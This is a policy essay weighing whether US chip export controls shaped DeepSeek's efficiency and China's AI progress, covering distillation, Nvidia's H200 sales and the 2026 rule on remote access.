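Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the controls had produced some of DeepSeek's efficiency. His best evidence was that DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for managing communication between chips. He said this was impossible in CUDA, Nvidia's usual programming platform, so the engineers used a much lower-level language called PTX. Giving up 15% of a chip's processing units made sense to him only because the H800's links were slow. He argued that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and skipped much of this work. American companies had not made the same effort because it was easier to keep buying better chips from Nvidia.

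The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* also identified the 20 processing units as the key innovation in V3's training. But the American rule slowed only some of the links DeepSeek used, so a developer with H100s would have had some reason to do the same.

Lizzi Lee, in *DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions*, warned that the controls risked speeding up Chinese innovation, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made much the same argument. The Diplomat (2025) added that without the controls, Chinese companies might simply have copied American companies' enormous capital spending.

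Amodei replied that the controls were "not the main factor" and that DeepSeek had very talented engineers. He and Thompson were partly discussing different innovations. Amodei singled out a way to store less data while a model processes text, and an unusually thorough use of the mixture-of-experts design. Both save memory or computing on any chip, so a company might want them regardless of the export rules. The communication work looks much more like a response to the H800.

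DeepSeek may also have needed many chips to develop methods that use fewer. Heim and Huang thought its earlier access to large clusters was probably crucial, because engineers find efficient methods by trial and error. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company and its parent had invested more than $500 million in chips, whereas some press accounts described DeepSeek as a small lab with few resources.

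If scarcity was the main cause of DeepSeek's efficiency, developers with plenty of chips should have remained much less efficient. Epoch's data offer some support for this. xAI used almost 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, released a month earlier, and the two models have almost the same score. That comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, though, because the version of Grok 3 that Epoch tested was not a reasoning model, unlike R1. A better comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's V3.1, both released in August 2025. OpenAI used about a third more compute and scored 139.6 to DeepSeek's 138.5, so a company with plenty of chips could be about as efficient as DeepSeek. OpenAI may have got there partly by copying DeepSeek's methods, however, and scarcity may still have made DeepSeek find them sooner.

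If scarcity made DeepSeek economise, it should economise less now that it has better chips. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Apparently DeepSeek kept economising after it obtained Blackwell chips, although it probably still had far fewer of them than its American rivals.

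Thompson also expected DeepSeek's methods to carry over to Huawei's Ascend chips, in which case the controls would have helped China do without Nvidia. DeepSeek has made some progress in that direction by supporting Ascend, which SemiAnalysis covered in detail in "The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis" in October 2026. But supporting Ascend is a smaller step than training a leading model on it, and DePue's fingerprints suggest that V4 was trained on Nvidia chips.

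The controls did not necessarily backfire, even if Thompson is right about the cause. If they had halved DeepSeek's compute, they would also have had to prompt a doubling in efficiency that DeepSeek would not otherwise have found, for the company to be no worse off. American companies could then have used the published method on many more chips. Thompson accepted that DeepSeek would have done better with more computing power. The controls are more likely to backfire in the long run, if they create a Chinese chip industry that would not otherwise exist.

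### How far behind is China?

There is little sign that the American lead has widened since R1, as it should have if Amodei was right that the controls would matter more as training runs grew. According to Epoch, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind, with performance close to GPT-5's.

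The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's tests included some that developers could not have seen in advance, and V4 Pro did much worse on those. It scored 46% on a private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, against 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44% on a private programming test, against 78%. The two models were nearly level on a mathematics exam, at 97% and 100%. Pilz and colleagues described this ceiling, where a test can't reveal the leader's advantage because all the models score close to full marks.

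Ceilings may also explain why percentage comparisons tend to make the gap look small. Stanford found a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence reported 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Neither figure measures how long China would need to catch up.

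The gap may nevertheless have narrowed during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on cybersecurity tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the best of them, including V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a challenge to the usual estimates of a six- to 12-month American lead. That headline overstated the change, because K3 was far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks in a joint American and British evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

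A lead of seven or eight months is much smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used almost 14 times as much compute for GPT-5 as the Chinese company Alibaba did for its best model of that summer. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer that relied on falling costs alone would need almost two years to make up a 14-fold difference. Both the GPT-5 estimate and the fourfold rate are rough guesses, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers had other help. Some may have come from better engineering and some from American models.

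### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer get part of the benefit of another company's training run without paying for it. It requires an account, an internet connection, and far fewer chips than the original developer used.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also said distillation had narrowed the gap with American models and cut the companies' research and compute costs, according to ExecutiveGov.

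The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly created fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that removed identifying information. They also allegedly asked models to narrate the reasoning behind answers already given, to extract reasoning that American providers keep hidden. The agencies thought this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

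The advisory also reopened the argument about V3's cost, because the agencies said the $5.6 million figure left out the cost of distilled data. If so, some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from American compute. But the agencies said DeepSeek's organised distillation campaigns began in late 2024, when V3 was already in training or close to it. Distillation therefore probably explains more about DeepSeek's later models than about V3, which made the company famous for low costs.

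Chip controls do little to stop distillation. American companies have to detect it themselves, and the agencies suggested that the companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web pointed out that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

Unlike ordinary efficiency gains, distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is better suited to following closely than to taking the lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind,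 citing both the crackdown on distillation and the export controls.

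## Would the United States do better to compete than to restrict chips?

Trump responded to DeepSeek by calling for competition, but people who wanted the United States to compete rather than restrict chips meant different things. Some wanted fewer rules for American companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wanted to keep selling to China so that Chinese developers would continue to depend on American technology. Others warned that restrictions would drive China to build its own chip industry. The United States could cut rules at home and still impose the strictest chip controls, but those controls would block the sales Huang wanted.

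### Fewer rules and more innovation

Trump had already begun to cut rules by revoking Biden's executive order on AI. Its best-known requirement was that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. That was a fairly light burden, so dropping it probably did little to speed up American research.

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson made a more serious case for competing. He objected to the thinking behind the chip controls, which he said was to compete through "the denial of innovation in the past" instead of through future innovation. He wanted American AI companies to stop campaigning for regulation and drop work that did not help them win. He accepted that the controls might help in the short term, but thought the United States was choosing a defensive strategy when it could win by competing openly.

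Supporters of the controls replied that the country could do both. Alexandr Wang had asked for faster innovation and tighter controls in one post. Amodei wrote in his essay that the controls were not "a way to duck the competition", because American companies would still need better models than Chinese ones. The rise in American AI spending since then supports their argument, and there is no sign that the controls made companies complacent.

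Restrictions reduce American companies' sales, which could leave them less money for research. So far Nvidia has done well with few licensed sales to China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, and only about 2% came from licensed data-centre chips for China. Some of the rest presumably came from chips that smugglers took to China.

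### Keeping China on American chips

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His argument is partly about software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and a company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt and retest its programs. Each company that switches helps Huawei find faults and improve its tools, which makes switching easier for the next one. The sales also give Huawei money to develop better chips. If Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, Huawei would have fewer customers and fewer developers writing for its chips.

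China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, so Huang is not a neutral judge of whether chip sales to China serve the United States. His argument could still be right, but it depends on whether Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's or add to them, which matters much less to Nvidia's profits.

Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips a year and Huawei can make 300,000. Huawei sells all 300,000 whether or not Nvidia sells in China, so every Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power and Huawei loses no revenue. If Huawei could make a million, Nvidia's sales would mostly replace Huawei's. Huang's argument about revenue therefore gets stronger as Huawei's output grows.

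Huawei's output has been limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Prices suggest that China is still short of AI chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for an older Nvidia chip if Huawei could supply enough good substitutes.

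So the hawks have the stronger argument about revenue, at least for now. Huang's argument about developers holds up better than his argument about revenue, because even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, Chinese companies with more Nvidia chips have less reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's.

### China's own chip industry

Thompson's larger worry was that the controls would, in the long run, create competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, where the United States was dominant. Huang made a similar argument in May 2025, calling the controls "a failure" and arguing that they had given Chinese chip companies more energy and more government support. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little commercial reason to try a weaker domestic chip. Once Washington cuts off supply, every large Chinese buyer needs a local supplier, and Beijing has a stronger reason to subsidise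 one.

The hawks reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, long before the AI chip controls of October 2022. So the controls did not create the policy, but they could have sped it up a good deal.

Washington's later offer of better chips to China was a rough test of this argument. If American restrictions were the main reason for Beijing's chip programme, the offer should have weakened the programme. Instead, Beijing limited purchases of the American chips. Thompson's side could answer that China had learned in 2022 how easily Washington could cut it off, and that no later offer could undo that lesson. If so, the controls did real long-term harm, but lifting them would reverse little of it.

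### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for H20 exports to China. The government told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which was the hawks' argument. But Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as important leverage in the two countries' tariff contest. A month later, BIS announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which American companies and allied governments had opposed.

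The H20 decision lasted three months, until July 2025, when Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Huang had made the same argument, but Lutnick had told senators in January that China should stop using American tools to compete. Lutnick also tied the decision to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August, Trump got Nvidia to agree to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, a condition that none of the arguments for competition would require. Chinese regulators meanwhile questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

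Trump went much further in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, which computes almost seven times as fast as the H20. The decision followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. The decision was based mainly on Huang's case for keeping Chinese customers, though the government also wanted a share of the money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia was to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States, pay a 25% import tariff and then send them to China. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

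In January 2026, BIS put the decision into a rule that allowed for sales, as Huang's side of the debate wanted, but with conditions the hawks favored. The agency would now consider each H200 application on its merits instead of presuming that it should refuse. Applicants had to meet "significant additional national security-related requirements", according to a BIS spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report. These included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

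Many in Congress thought the conditions were too weak or, like Moolenaar in his January letter, pressed the government to enforce them strictly. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

In November 2026 Mast used his power under the export control law to publish the licence records. They include approvals for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Alibaba could buy 75,000 chips, and Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000. The Pentagon's listing makes it hard for the government to argue that it had approved only customers without military ties, though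 it does not prove that the armed forces would have used these chips, since both companies run large commercial businesses. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries in some of the sales.

### Why so few H200s reached China

American approval led to few deliveries at first. On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Mast's committee that Nvidia had shipped a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales later rose, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, still far below what the licences allowed.

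| H200s and similar chips for Chinese companies | Number |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | More than 3.4 million |
| BIS had approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit, as of July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would cover | Roughly 65,000 to 100,000 |

The last figure is a rough calculation. A year before prices tripled, an H200 server cost about $37,500 per chip, including the server's other parts, and Nvidia's own price was probably lower. At $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion pays for 64,000 to 96,000 chips.

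American terms explain part of the delay. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that the licensing process had taken more than half a year and allowed only "limited volumes". But BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips, including AMD's, two months before Kessler called the shipments trivial. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the released records are marked "Approved, not shipped". If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, a shortage cannot be the main explanation either. Chinese companies also wanted the chips, judging by the prices they were paying on the unofficial market.

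That leaves Beijing as the main obstacle. In December 2025, David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. By July 2026, Chinese officials were reportedly telling companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries came under import licences granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

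These events count against Huang's argument in its simplest form. Even when Washington allows American companies to sell, Beijing can stop Chinese companies from buying. Beijing wanted Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and was reserving the inference market for domestic suppliers, so Huawei could gain customers and developers even while the H200 was legally on sale. This is close to what the hawks had predicted, that China would use American chips to fill a gap until it could make its own.

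But Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to the Reuters report on the Hong Kong stockpile. The card is weak enough to comply with American rules, yet the orders are worth more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed H200-generation sales in that quarter. If Beijing lets the cards in, they may do more than the H200 to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. They would also give China a lot more computing power.

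The H200 did not quickly end China's chip shortage, as the hawks had feared it would. This should give them little reassurance, because Beijing's import policy limited the supply more than American conditions did. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so licensed chips stored there have already passed the American checks, and Beijing could admit them at any time.

The size of the stockpile is puzzling. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, over six times the licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler had also said in July that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or some had arrived by other routes. The number may also be too high, since Reuters relied on two unnamed people for it.

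### Overseas data centres

On 19 November 2026 the administration tightened a different part of the controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect that day, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to centres that provide Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang, who had resigned the week before amid questions about his relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

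Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had 2,048 H800s, which have the same score, so it would have been at 2.7 times the threshold. The 750 Blackwell chips at the low end of Will DePue's range for V4 would also exceed it.

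Operators have to count data centres together only if the centres share work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of several separate data centres. It could run finished models that way, but training a large one would be much harder.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications to supply such centres case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also excludes the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

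The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified these measures with the hawks' argument that China could use rented chips to train models for weapons development or cyber-espionage. But its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", which is Huang's aim. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which Warren and Hawley had wanted to strengthen, but restored some of its control over chips in third countries.

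According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, even though BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting sales to Megaspeed.

### Nvidia stops selling

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and forecast no sales of them. She gave no reason. The American licences remained valid, so the new rule had not forced Nvidia to stop. Beijing's limits, the scandal and the prospect of hearings in Congress could each explain the decision. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as telling analysts that "national security dynamics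 are making major changes in our marketplace".

Three days later, Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed. "The proper chip restrictions are in place", he told CNBC, adding that the government had curtailed remote access. His position combines both sides' ideas, allowing direct sales of older chips while restricting access to the newest ones. It is too early to say whether remote access has fallen, because existing data centres have until February to obtain licences.

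Huang had returned as chief executive by the time he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he still argued that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he did not ask to resume H200 sales, and he admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. He also wrote that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Few hawks would object to that principle, which is compatible with strict limits on what Nvidia sells to China.

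Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted to go further. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was speaking of smuggling and remote access, and his opening statement did not say whether sales of licensed H200s should stop too. Warren's objection also covered the sales that the government had approved, and she accused Huang and his "friends in the Trump administration" of selling out national security for money.
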